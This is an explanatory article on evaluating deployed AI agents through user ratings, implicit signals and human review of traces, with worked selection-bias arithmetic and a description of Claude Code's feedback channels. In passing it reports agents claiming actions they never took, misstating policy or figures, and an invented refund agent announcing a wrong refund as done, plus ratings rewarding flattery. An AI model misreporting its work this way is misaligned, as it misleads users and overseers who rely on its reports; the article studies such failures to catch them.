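# Using human review and user feedback to improve deployed AI agents

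## What users and reviewers tell the makers of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a terminal or a company's database. The model calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it stops with an answer or a finished piece of work. Simon Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition by Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, who describes agents as "models using tools in a loop". A deployed agent is one that people use for their own purposes, outside its makers' tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with agents, in uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage.

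The makers of a deployed agent can learn how well it works from users and reviewers. Users, the people the agent works for, rate its work, complain about it, correct it or stop using the agent. Reviewers read records of what the agent did and judge it on the makers' behalf. They can see nearly all of what the agent did, most of which users don't see, but they have to work out what the user wanted.

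### One session, step by step

A session is everything that passes between one user and the agent, from opening the conversation to leaving it. The trace is the stored record of the session. It consists of the messages, the tool calls, their results and any reasoning the model wrote out that the system keeps. According to *Tracing*, the manual for OpenAI's recording tool, a developer can look up the tool's name for each call, the arguments (the values the agent passed to it), the result, the duration and whether the call completed or failed. Someone who read only the closing message would learn almost nothing about the activity in one of the manual's recorded examples, which contains 11 model responses and 10 tool calls by a main agent and two helpers within 97 seconds.

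OpenAI uses "trace" for the record of one cycle of work within a session, while hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers, uses it for the record of a whole user session. The wider sense is better for judging service, because a user may complain several messages after the mistake. A work segment is the shorter stretch from one user command until the agent stops working.

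Take an invented shop whose agent handles refunds. A customer has two recent orders, and the trace of the session runs as follows.

1. The user writes that the headphones crackle and asks for the money back.
2. The agent queries the order database with the customer's number. The result lists order 5108, headphones, $60, and order 5180, a phone case, $24.
3. The agent looks up the refund policy, which allows a full refund on faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. The headphones arrived nine days ago.
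4. The agent calls the refund tool with order number 5180. The tool returns "success" and an amount of $24.
5. The agent writes that the refund for the headphones has gone through and that the money will arrive within five working days.

The user writes back "great, thank you", clicks the thumbs-up and closes the window.

Like a star rating or a bug report, that thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. The thanks and the quiet exit are implicit feedback, which the makers infer from what the user does or writes for other reasons. According to a guide from Langfuse, which sells tracing software, explicit ratings are unambiguous but rare and skewed toward unhappy users, whereas implicit signals exist for every trace but need interpretation. Implicit feedback can also be negative, and the kinds that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) distinguishes include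 rephrasing a request and pointing out an error.

The refund went to the wrong order, but both kinds of feedback are favourable because the user has seen only the messages, and nothing in them looks wrong. The mistake is two swapped digits in one argument at step 4. Of the three, only review, in which a person reads the trace and judges it, can catch the mistake that day, and only if the reviewer opens the tool call. In a week or so the user may notice $24 on a bank statement where $60 should be and write again, but that complaint will be in a different session, and somebody will have to connect the two.

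### Satisfaction, task and conduct

"Did the session go well?" combines three questions: whether the user was satisfied, whether the agent did the task, and whether it behaved acceptably along the way. In the invented session the answers are yes, no and no. Small changes to the story give other combinations. If the headphones had arrived 45 days ago and the agent had politely refused a refund, the user would be unhappy even though the agent had behaved correctly. If the agent had skipped the policy check and refunded the right order on day 45, the user would be delighted and the task would be done, but the agent would have broken the shop's rules.

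In one study, users were about as likely to report success when an agent's work failed an automated check as when it passed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 451 people played the customers of an airline and a shop, on 165 tasks from a standard benchmark. Three people tried each task, always with the same agent. Afterwards, the customers judged whether the agent had succeeded, and a program compared the final state of the database with the expected one. The customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that failed the database check and 67% of the runs that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing runs unsuccessful or only partly successful.

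The study supports the conclusion that neither the customers' verdict nor the check's can replace the other. The 70.6% figure does not measure how often real users are mistaken, because the customers were playing a role, with none of their own money at stake, and the study used a single agent model. The check also has faults. It cannot tell a finished task from a correct refusal, and later audits found errors in the benchmark.

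Part of the reason is what users get to see. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who send an agent to do things on websites. In 800 runs, the agent failed a task that required an action, such as placing an order. The simulated users judged 56% of these tasks done when the agent reported back, and 27% once they saw what had actually changed on the site. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since some users had asked the agent to stop at a draft and the check counted the stop as a failure. In 646 runs where the agent met every requirement, 25.9% of the satisfaction ratings were still 3 or lower out of 5. Because a model played the users, these figures are weak evidence of the rates among real people, but the drop from 56% to 27% happened because the simulated users first judged the tasks without seeing what had changed, as in the refund session.

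An agent's conduct needs separate review even when the database ends up correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on the same benchmark and found that 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking or misstating the company's policy, giving the customer a wrong figure, or claiming an action the agent never took. A language model graded the runs. The researchers read all 131 successes it had flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them, which checks for false alarms but not for violations the model missed. The count also gives a slightly garbled rule the same weight as an unauthorised payment, so the upper figure may make the problem seem worse than it is.

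One of their cases resembles the refund session. A simulated customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the profile, which listed the membership as "regular", but passed the customer to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". A colleague who trusted that summary might well have paid Gold-level compensation. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because it checked only whether the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, so the error could be found only by reading the transcript.

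Cao and colleagues make such reading systematic by sorting an agent's steps into reads, writes and messages, and attaching questions to each. In their example, a customer wants to move a flight, and the change carries a $50 fee. When the agent reads the booking, has the customer proved who they are? When it quotes the fare and the fee, do they match the booking and the policy? When it changes the booking, has the customer agreed, and do the rules permit the change? When it confirms, does the confirmation match what is now in the database? In the invented session, the lookup and the policy check pass this kind of review, but the agent writes to an order nobody had mentioned, and its closing message does not match that write. For an agent that cancels orders, hamel.dev suggests similarly checking whether it chose the right order and whether it waited for the tool to succeed before telling the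 user. The refund agent would pass the second check but fail the first, because it waited for the tool to succeed but issued the wrong refund.

Only the user knows whether they were satisfied. Their rating is direct evidence, their behaviour is indirect evidence, and a reviewer's opinion about their satisfaction is a guess.

Judging whether the agent did the task requires knowing what the user wanted and what happened, and these two facts are often found in different places. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, where an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the database holds a reservation. A program can easily check the outcome once somebody has told it what to look for. For a refund task, the guide's example checks include whether the refund has the status "processed" and is for no more than $100. The $24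 refund for the phone case would pass both. In live use, the right order number follows from the user's own words, and a reviewer with the full trace can compare those words with the tool call. But even a reviewer can't check the agent's work against a requirement the user left unsaid. Among the runs in which a simulated user's phrasing of the request lowered the agent's score, Li and colleagues found that 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned.

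Judging an agent's conduct is mostly a job for reviewers, because users seldom know the company's rules and sometimes gain when the agent breaks them. Users will not complain about an overgenerous refund, for example, but they can usefully report that an agent was rude or ignored a plain instruction.

Makers still need users, even for questions of quality that a model could in principle judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) looked at real conversations in which only one of two revised answers fixed what the user had complained about. A model grader preferred that answer in only 34% to 54% of cases. However, a model had also decided which answer counted as the fix, and human annotators agreed only weakly with its choices.

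### How the methods compare

In its January 2026 guide, mentioned earlier, Anthropic compares six ways to find out how well an agent is working, including user feedback and human review. It divides human review into informal reading of transcripts and systematic studies with trained raters.

| Method | Strengths, according to Anthropic | Weaknesses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, without real users | Fast and repeatable; can run on every change; no harm to users | Cost effort to build and maintain; give false confidence if they do not match real use |
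| Production monitoring (metrics and errors in the live system) | Reveals real behaviour at scale; catches what artificial tests miss | Problems reach users first; noisy signals; no right answers to grade against |
| A/B tests (two versions, random assignment) | Measure actual user outcomes; control for other causes | Take days or weeks and enough traffic; say little about why a number moved |
| User feedback | Brings up problems nobody foresaw, with real examples attached; tends to move with the product's goals | Few users give it, and those few select themselves; over-represents serious problems; seldom includes the reason for a failure; harms users if it is the main way of catching faults |
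| Transcript reading | Builds a feel for how the agent fails; catches subtle faults that automated checks miss; helps settle what "good" means | Slow; does not scale; uneven coverage; tired or differing reviewers; seldom yields clear numbers |
| Systematic human studies | The most trusted quality judgements, from several raters; suit subjective tasks; help improve model graders | Expensive and slow; hard to repeat often; raters disagree; law, finance and medicine need experts |

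The guide also suggests when to use each method. Teams run automated tests before launch and on every change, start monitoring at launch, and run A/B tests only when they have a significant change and enough traffic. They sort through user feedback constantly and read a sample of transcripts every week. They use systematic studies to check model graders against people, or to judge work so subjective that human consensus is the only standard available.

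These are practitioners' judgements, and the comparison comes without measurements, but most of it is hard to dispute. The weaknesses listed for user feedback all concern which complaints arrive, and they omit the user who is satisfied after a failed session. hamel.dev comes closer to covering this, warning that a team which picks traces by negative feedback will miss the problems users don't report. The remark that feedback often correlates with product goals needs care, because customers' verdicts in the role-play study barely tracked the state of the database. Ratings may be a good measure of whether people will come back but a much worse one of whether refunds go to the right order.

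### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 20,000 sessions a week, each with a different user, and 20% of those users come away dissatisfied. That makes 4,000 dissatisfied users a week and 16,000 satisfied ones. The makers are still trying to find out that percentage. They also cannot read every trace. At five minutes each, 20,000 traces would take about 1,670 hours, a full working week for about 42 people. If only 1% of the satisfied users had a refund go wrong as in the headphones session, there would be 160 wrong refunds a week that users did not complain about on the day.

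A team improves a deployed agent in roughly this order. It first asks users for ratings and checks how much those who answer differ from those who don't (selection bias). It looks for more feedback in what users do and write, and for cases where they approve of bad work, including work that pleases them at the expense of the truth (sycophancy). Then it chooses which sessions people will review, lays out each long run so that a reviewer can follow it, and settles on questions that different reviewers will answer the same way. The team uses the resulting judgements to build repeatable tests and automatic graders, which are programs or models that score work in place of a person. It can then compare a new version of the agent with the old one by live users' ratings and, if it chooses, train the agent on the feedback.

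## Asking users for ratings, and who answers

A team that asks users for ratings has to decide what the rating refers to, when the question appears, which answers it allows, whether to ask for a reason and how often to ask. Each decision affects what the ratings mean, and most also affect which users answer.

### What users rate, and when

A rating button beside each message shows exactly which message a user is complaining about. But the rating may cover only the message and not the work behind it, as the refund customer's thumbs-up did. A rating for the whole session covers everything that happened, but if it is low, a reviewer has to work out which of perhaps a dozen requests went wrong.

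Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, chose the work segment as the unit for users to rate. They studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that asks for one to five stars each time it stops working on a command. They compare this to rating a ride when it ends, and argue that people give more focused answers about a task that has just finished. They then average the ratings within a session. Averaging can hide a failure: segments rated 5, 5 and 1 average 3.67. A team that wants to find the bad segment should keep the separate ratings too.

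Feedback can also concern something outside the conversation. According to Datadog's *End-User Feedback*, part of the manual for a monitoring product, developers can attach a rating to one recorded step, a trace, a session, or an outside item such as an incident or a report. To rate an outside item, they must first tag the agent's steps with the item's identifier. This would help the invented shop connect the headphones customer's later complaint to the original session. The customer's number would be a safer tag than the order number, because the agent used the wrong order number and a search for the headphones order might miss the faulty refund.

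That customer's case also shows a problem with asking early. A programmer can often run new code before rating it, but a customer can't check a refund until it arrives five working days later. The shop could ask about the conversation when it ends, and ask a week later whether the right amount came. Langfuse's *User Feedback* describes how a company's own server can add such late answers to the original trace, for example after a follow-up survey or when a support ticket closes.

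A request for a rating should not appear while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes short surveys that a company's administrators can send to their staff. The survey appears after a reply in chat, or after Claude finishes responding in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it never interrupts a running task.

### Scales, reasons and interruptions

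Thumbs up or down are the easiest rating for users to give, but they have no middle option for a mixed experience, such as getting a refund only after three rounds of explanation. Claude Code's session survey does have one. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation listed the possible answers as 1, 2, 3 or dismiss. Five stars allow finer distinctions, although two people may give different ratings to the same experience. Thumbs are enough for a team that mainly wants to find bad sessions to read. A team comparing two versions of an agent gets more information per answer from a finer scale, which matters when few people answer.

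Neither scale records the reason for a rating, and users explain little unless asked. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 38,992, just under 4%, contained feedback. Much of it was as short as "wrong". People typed these remarks during the conversation, so the figure is not a survey response rate, but it suggests that people rarely volunteer a judgement.

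To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of conversational systems. They grouped the obstacles into common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with six aids aimed at these obstacles and had 20 people complete the same tasks with it and with ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids. Participants in a feedback study are probably more patient than customers seeking refunds, so the result is better evidence that wording and layout matter than of how much a shop would gain by changing them.

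A sensible compromise is to store the rating as soon as the user clicks, then offer an optional comment box. The team then keeps the rating even if the user closes the box. Requiring a reason would drive away users with mild opinions, leaving ratings from those who felt strongly enough to type.

Asking more often brings in more answers but tries users' patience. OpenHands asks after every work segment. According to *Telemetry / Misc*, a copy of Claude Code's settings documentation, Claude Code shows its survey at random in eligible sessions. Users can set the probability, and the example value is 0.05. At that rate, a developer with two eligible sessions every working day would see the survey about twice a month. Anthropic's organisational surveys go to each user once.

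Even occasional questions annoy some users. The blog post *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code* complains of a survey that pops up "mid-flow" and gives the setting that turns it off. One post does not show how common this annoyance is, but it illustrates that users may still be working when the agent pauses, and that annoyed users can turn the survey off for good, which excludes them from later ratings.

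### Claude Code: the rating, the transcript and the report

Many products attach a user's thumbs-down to the conversation automatically. Claude Code asks separately for the rating and for permission to look at the session. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, when Claude Code asks "How is Claude doing this session?", Anthropic records only the rating, not messages, code or other session data. Dismissing the question also counts as a response.

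Users may then see a second question, about whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. "Yes" uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any helper agents and the raw session log. The software first removes text that matches known patterns for credentials to other services, such as API keys, but it uploads source code and file contents as they are. "No" sends nothing, and "Don't ask again" sends nothing and also stops the question in future sessions. Users in organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain no data never see this question.

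Claude Code users can report a fault at any time by typing `/feedback`, which sends the full conversation history, including code. They can also open an issue in the tool's public repository.

| Channel | What Anthropic receives | How long it keeps the transcript | Training of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session survey | The rating or dismissal | It receives none | Anthropic rules it out |
| Transcript request after the survey | Conversation, helpers' transcripts, session log | Up to 6 months | Anthropic rules it out |
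| `/feedback` report | Full conversation, including code | 5 years | Anthropic "may use your feedback to improve our products and services" |

The wording for `/feedback` is broader than the survey's and contains no promise to keep the reports out of training. Answering the survey doesn't change the account's ordinary data settings. On consumer plans, users choose whether Anthropic may train on their sessions, and it keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. For commercial customers, the standard retention period is 30 days, and Anthropic does not train on their sessions unless they opt in. So if a developer has allowed training, Anthropic can train on the session but not on the survey answers given during it.

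In summer 2026 Anthropic made reporting problems less work for Claude Code users by letting Claude draft the reports. When something goes wrong in a session, Claude can write a report and queue it on the user's machine without interrupting the conversation. The user opens `/feedback` to read the draft, which goes to Anthropic only if the user approves it. A cap limits the number of drafts per session. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.212* (2026), a third party's release notes, lists the feature under July 16, and Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) announced it in the week of August 24–28.

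When the agent drafts the report, users don't have to describe the fault themselves, so people who would otherwise not have bothered may report it. But the agent can only report problems it has detected. The refund agent received the word "success" and an amount, so it would have had nothing to report. A user in a hurry may also approve the agent's explanation of its own mistake without checking it, so a reviewer should check the explanation against the trace.

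The separate permission protects users, but it makes low ratings harder for the makers to diagnose. They can still count ratings on their own, and if the share of low ratings doubles the day after a release, something has probably gone wrong. The count doesn't show what. Four hundred thumbs-down at the refund shop might come from wrong orders, correct refusals or slow replies, and each would need a different repair. To find the cause, the makers need the traces. In Langfuse's example, the server gives each reply the identifier of its trace, and the thumbs button sends that identifier back with a 1 or a 0 and any comment. A reviewer can then filter for the zeros and open each trace.

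Commercial arrangements can leave a similar gap. By default, Claude Code shows the session survey regardless of which company's cloud supplies the model, but `/feedback` is off for users who access Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

### What unequal response rates do to the result

Suppose a share p of users are dissatisfied. Of these, a share r1 give a rating, while a share r0 of the satisfied users do. Assume too that everybody who answers does so honestly, with a thumbs-down if dissatisfied and a thumbs-up if satisfied. Among N sessions there will be N·p·r1 negative ratings and N·(1 − p)·r0 positive ones. N cancels when one divides the negatives by the total:

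observed negative share = p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0)

The invented refund agent handles 20,000 sessions a week, and 20% of its users are dissatisfied. If 10% of the 4,000 dissatisfied users answer, they give 400 negative ratings. If 3% of the 16,000 satisfied users answer, they give 480 positive ones. So 400 of the 880 ratings, or 45%, are negative, which is more than twice the true share of dissatisfied users.

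Now suppose the shop moves the thumbs buttons into a menu, and only 6% of the dissatisfied users still use them, while the satisfied users answer as before. Negative ratings fall to 240 of 720, or 33%. A manager would see a drop of 12 points, although nothing has improved. A real improvement could produce a smaller drop. If the original response rates held and dissatisfaction fell from 20% to 15%, the negative share would fall only to 37%.

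The formula is easier to reason about in odds, the number of negatives for each positive. The true odds are p/(1 − p), and the observed odds are the true odds multiplied by r1/r0. For the refund agent, the true odds are 0.25 and the ratio of response rates is 3.33, so the observed odds are 0.83, which again means 45% of ratings are negative. The response rates affect the result only through their ratio, and collecting ratings from ten times as many sessions would not reduce the error.

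The usual margin of error does not reflect this, because it covers only random variation among people who answer. For 400 negatives among 880 ratings, it is about plus or minus 3 points, so a dashboard might show a range of 42% to 49% when the true figure is 20%. Without any assumption about the 19,120 unrated sessions, the ratings establish only that between 2% and 98% of users were dissatisfied.

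Asking permission to read the transcript filters users a second time. Suppose that in the same invented shop, 30% of users who gave a thumbs-down agree to share the session, compared with 10% of those who gave a thumbs-up. Reviewers then receive 120 thumbs-down sessions and 48 thumbs-up sessions, so 71% of what they read comes from dissatisfied users. This sample is useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are.

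### Who actually answers

Practitioners, including Langfuse, commonly expect unhappy users to answer more often. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a live system where ratings put the share of satisfactory answers at 34%, while the corrected figure was 83%. By the formula above, a gap that large would require dissatisfied users to be nine or ten times as likely to answer as satisfied ones. The 83% is an estimate, so the case shows how large the gap might be but doesn't establish that it was that large.

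In OpenHands, by contrast, the ratings were mostly favorable. Users rated about 5% of interactions, giving an average of 4.07 out of 5. Those who gave no rating may have been even happier. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, including the kind of task, the user's tone and the agent's failures. Only the number of user messages differed much. Its rank-biserial correlation was 0.32, which means that a randomly chosen rated session would have more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. For the other features, the differences were around 0.1 or less.

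Chen and colleagues infer that silent users probably meet similar problems but don't rate them. That is plausible, and the comparison is reassuring about the mix of tasks, but it can't show whether satisfaction affects the decision to answer, because nobody knows how satisfied the silent users were. The difference in the number of messages may also matter more than its size suggests, because a long session can be a symptom of failure. When the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found users sending message after message to get past repeated errors.

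Part of the difference may come from how often users are asked. OpenHands asks for a rating after each work segment, so users who give more commands get more chances to answer. If a user had a 2% chance of answering each request, ten requests would yield at least one rating about 18% of the time. Long sessions would then be over-represented among rated sessions even if users' moods had no effect on whether they answered.

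Sharma and colleagues offer a more general account, drawn from organisational psychology, in which people give detailed feedback when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the social downsides. If so, the direction of the bias depends on the product. A customer has a reason to click thumbs-down if they hope it will get them a refund, but not if they have already found another shop. Users may also give a good rating simply because they enjoyed the agent's company, so ratings can reward flattery as well as good work.

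Some users are never asked for a rating. Claude Code's survey doesn't appear for users who have turned off its collection of usage data or set a general do-not-track option. These users may be more cautious or more expert than the rest, and changing the survey question won't capture their opinions.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is for the software to ask a random sample of users and record everyone it asked. This stops eager users from nominating themselves, but it doesn't affect which of the sampled users reply. If the shop prompts users in 1,000 of its 20,000 sessions, about 200 will be dissatisfied and 800 satisfied. If they answer at the old rates of 10% and 3%, the shop gets 20 negative and 24 positive ratings, so the negative share is still 45%.

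Asking only 1,000 people helps because the shop can then send reminders, time the question better or offer each person a $5 voucher. If these raised the response rates to 50% among dissatisfied users and 40% among satisfied ones, there would be 100 negative and 320 positive ratings, or 24% negative, close to the true 20%. High response rates limit the bias because neither group's rate can exceed 100%. When 40% of satisfied users answer, dissatisfied users can be at most two and a half times as likely to do so. A team should also record how often the question appeared, as Anthropic does for its organisational surveys, because the number of answers alone doesn't give a response rate.

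The shop can go further by following up with people who didn't respond. In the sample of 1,000 with the old response rates, 956 people stayed silent. The shop picks 100 of them at random and phones until it has reached them all. It should find that about 19 are dissatisfied, which implies about 182 among the 956. Adding the 20 who had already complained gives an estimate of 202 in 1,000, or 20%. The margin of error is wide, at about 7 points either way, but the estimate is centred on the true rate.

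Some of the 100 will never pick up, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale. The delay can also change the answers. By the time the shop calls, the headphones customer, who was satisfied on the day, may have seen the bank statement and become dissatisfied. The later answer is better for judging refunds, but the shop shouldn't compare it directly with ratings given on the day.

Weighting takes less work, because it uses only information the team already has. The team divides sessions into groups, calculates the dissatisfied share among the raters in each group, and averages these shares, weighting each by the group's total number of sessions, rated or not. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. Suppose 5,000 of the shop's sessions concern refunds, with half the users dissatisfied, and 15,000 concern deliveries, with 10% dissatisfied. The overall share is again 20%. Suppose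 also that 10% of refund users and 2% of delivery users answer, whether or not they are satisfied.

The shop then receives 500 ratings about refunds, 250 of them negative, and 300 about deliveries, 30 of them negative. The raw negative share is 280 of 800, or 35%. Weighting the 50% for refunds by one quarter and the 10% for deliveries by three quarters recovers exactly 20%.

The weighting works because satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group were equally likely to answer. Suppose instead that dissatisfied users answer at 10% and satisfied users at 3% in both groups. Refunds then bring 250 negative and 75 positive ratings, a negative share of 77%. Deliveries bring 150 negative and 405 positive, or 27% negative. The weighted average is 40%, barely better than the raw 45% and still twice the true 20%. Weighting corrects the mix of topics, but most of the error comes from dissatisfied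 users answering more often within each topic. Finer groups won't help as long as that remains so.

The team can't calculate the dissatisfied share and the two response rates from the ratings alone, because those are three unknowns and the team observes only two numbers for each group, the negative and positive ratings as shares of all sessions. The shop's 400 negative and 480 positive ratings from 20,000 sessions fit each of these rows exactly.

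| Dissatisfied users | Share of dissatisfied users who answer | Share of satisfied users who answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 45% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 6% |

Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem in simulations. They took a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, treated GPT-4's scores of the answers as the truth, and simulated users whose likelihood of giving feedback depended on topic and satisfaction. The average of the raw ratings was off from the true average by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped the conversations by topic but had little prior information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. With rough prior estimates of those rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

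The shop can't tell from its thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts how much more willing dissatisfied users are to answer, because both counts are the same in every row of the table. It needs another source for that estimate. The researchers are therefore too optimistic when they say that an operator can get the necessary estimates from the feedback channel itself, by seeing how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up.

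Following up with a random sample of users can show how much more likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating. If the shop's telephone calls put dissatisfaction at 20% in a week when 45% of ratings were negative, dissatisfied users must have been about 3.3 times as likely to answer. As long as that ratio holds, the shop can estimate the odds of dissatisfaction in later weeks without more calls, by dividing the odds of a negative rating by 3.3. If the rating buttons then move into the menu and the ratio falls to 2, 33% of ratings will be negative, and dividing by 3.3 will give an estimate of 13% even though dissatisfaction is still 20%. The shop therefore needs to repeat the calls from time to time, and whenever it changes how it asks for ratings.

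## Reading feedback in what users do and write

Most users never rate an agent's reply, but almost all of them do something after it, such as writing again, undoing the work, asking for a person or leaving. Search engine makers were among the first to rely on this kind of evidence, because few searchers would grade a page of results, while their clicks could be recorded with no extra effort from them.

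In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested what a click on a search result means. They had students answer ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To check whether the first result was simply better, the researchers ran a second round in which they secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. In the swapped lists, there were 17 cases where the student clicked only one of the top two results and independent judges thought the second was more promising. In ten of those cases, the student clicked the first. Students who saw reversed lists clicked worse results. A click therefore depended on the result's position and the other results shown, as well as on its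 quality.

To correct for this, they treated clicks as comparisons. If a student clicked the third result but not the second, the researchers inferred that the student preferred the third. These inferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. An agent usually delivers one piece of work, so its makers rarely have a skipped alternative to compare it with. But users' behaviour still depends on what the product shows them and how much they trust it.

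### Signals and their two readings

Each of the common signals has an innocent explanation as well as a damning one.

| What the user does | Damning reading | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a follow-up message | The agent misunderstood or left something out | The user is building on finished work |
| Interrupts the agent | It was going wrong | The user has enough, or wants to do the next step |
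| Undoes or rewrites an edit | The edit was bad | The user changed their mind |
| Keeps an edit | The user never checked it | The edit was good |
| Retries a request | The first attempt failed | The user wants a second version to choose from |
| Ends up with a human colleague | The agent could not cope | The case needed a person's authority |
| Leaves without a word | The user gave up | The user got what they came for |

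Practitioners disagree about whether some signals indicate success or failure. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz, engineers at the coding tool Cursor, describe using a language model to read users' replies. They treat a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success, and a user pasting in an error trace as reliable evidence of failure. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing agents' failures, lists an abrupt change of topic as a sign that the user gave up. Both readings are reasonable in their own settings. A programmer who asks for the next feature has probably run the last one, whereas a customer who requests a refund and then suddenly asks about opening hours may have given up on the refund.

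*TRACE* handles the uncertainty by giving explicit signals a weight of 1.0, strong implicit ones 0.8 and medium ones 0.5. The system multiplies each weight by the detector's confidence and passes the session on for diagnosis if the highest product reaches 0.7 or if there is any explicit signal. Because the rule uses the highest product and not the sum, medium signals can't reach 0.7 however many there are. This is cautious, but it discards sessions where the only evidence is several weak hints that agree. The system also counts abandoning a session as an explicit signal, so which sessions are diagnosed depends heavily on how the software detects an abrupt ending.

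There is some evidence about why users interrupt agents. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which could be the agent's fault or the user's for leaving something out. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed their requirements.

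More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. They were more likely to let Claude run without approving each action, so they may have been stepping in when necessary instead of approving actions in advance. As a team's users gain experience, its interruption rate could nearly double even if the agent stays the same.

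Handover to a person is also ambiguous. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) calls it a common misconception that a high handover rate means the AI is failing, and recommends that the system start the handover before a frustrated user has to ask repeatedly. Suppose the invented shop reserves refunds above $500 for its staff. The agent is right to hand over a customer with a faulty $700 television after one message, but it has failed if the headphones customer has to ask for "a human" three times first. Both cases add one to the handover count, so the shop should also record who asked for the handover and how many messages it took.

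Users often give no sign that an agent has failed, which makes their silence hard to interpret. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation.

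Many of these users had little chance to complain, since 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Users also didn't confirm the labels, so some of the walkaways may have been people who left because they got a good enough answer. Even so, a team that counts only complaints would miss at least half of the failures the model found.

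### Finding feedback in the text

A user's message is more informative than the fact that they left, but using messages as feedback requires a way to sort millions of them. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) proposed five categories of feedback that later researchers have adopted. One of the three applied them by hand to 300 conversations from a public collection of chats with 25 models. After offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 223 remained, and 77 of those contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

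| Category | Invented example from the refund shop | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I'm asking for a refund on my headphones" | 37 |
| Points out an error and supplies the fix | "No, the headphones, not the phone case" | 18 |
| Points out an error without the fix | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure it takes five days?" | 24 |
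| Praises the work | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

Complaints far outnumber praise. A correction may get the user a better answer, while thanking the agent gets the user nothing, so a low count of thanks is weak evidence that the agent did bad work.

To apply the categories at scale, the researchers gave a language model the five definitions, each with a short example, followed by a conversation. The model had to return the category and the exact words that expressed the feedback. A script then discarded any result with a category outside the five or a quotation that did not appear in a user's message. The script could not detect a real quotation with the wrong category, so the researchers also compared the results with the hand labels.

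The model returned 134 cases, and 58 of them matched the 101 found by hand. Its precision (the share of its finds that were right) was 43%, and its recall (the share of the real cases it found) was a little under 60%. It put only 38 in the right category, though it never confused praise with complaint. Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. After a chatbot explained how it worked, a user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it a new question.

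People disagree about such cases too. When a second person labelled some of the same conversations, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65 for whether a message contained feedback at all (1 would be perfect). *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports a similar kappa, 0.70, when two people labelled every user message after the opening request. Their agreement fell to 0.60 when they had to choose among all five categories and "no feedback". On those fully labelled conversations, a small OpenAI model with worked examples in its prompt reached 61% precision and found 36% of the feedback. Both extraction tests used older models, and a current one would probably do better, but a program can't agree with human labels much more than people agree with each other.

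Correctly labelled feedback still needs interpretation. The same study found that, in one of its two collections, praise often came after the model had complied with a harmful request. Many complaints also express one person's taste. In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints they had extracted contained something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. Whether the wording of complaints helps to improve answers is discussed later, with tests and graders.

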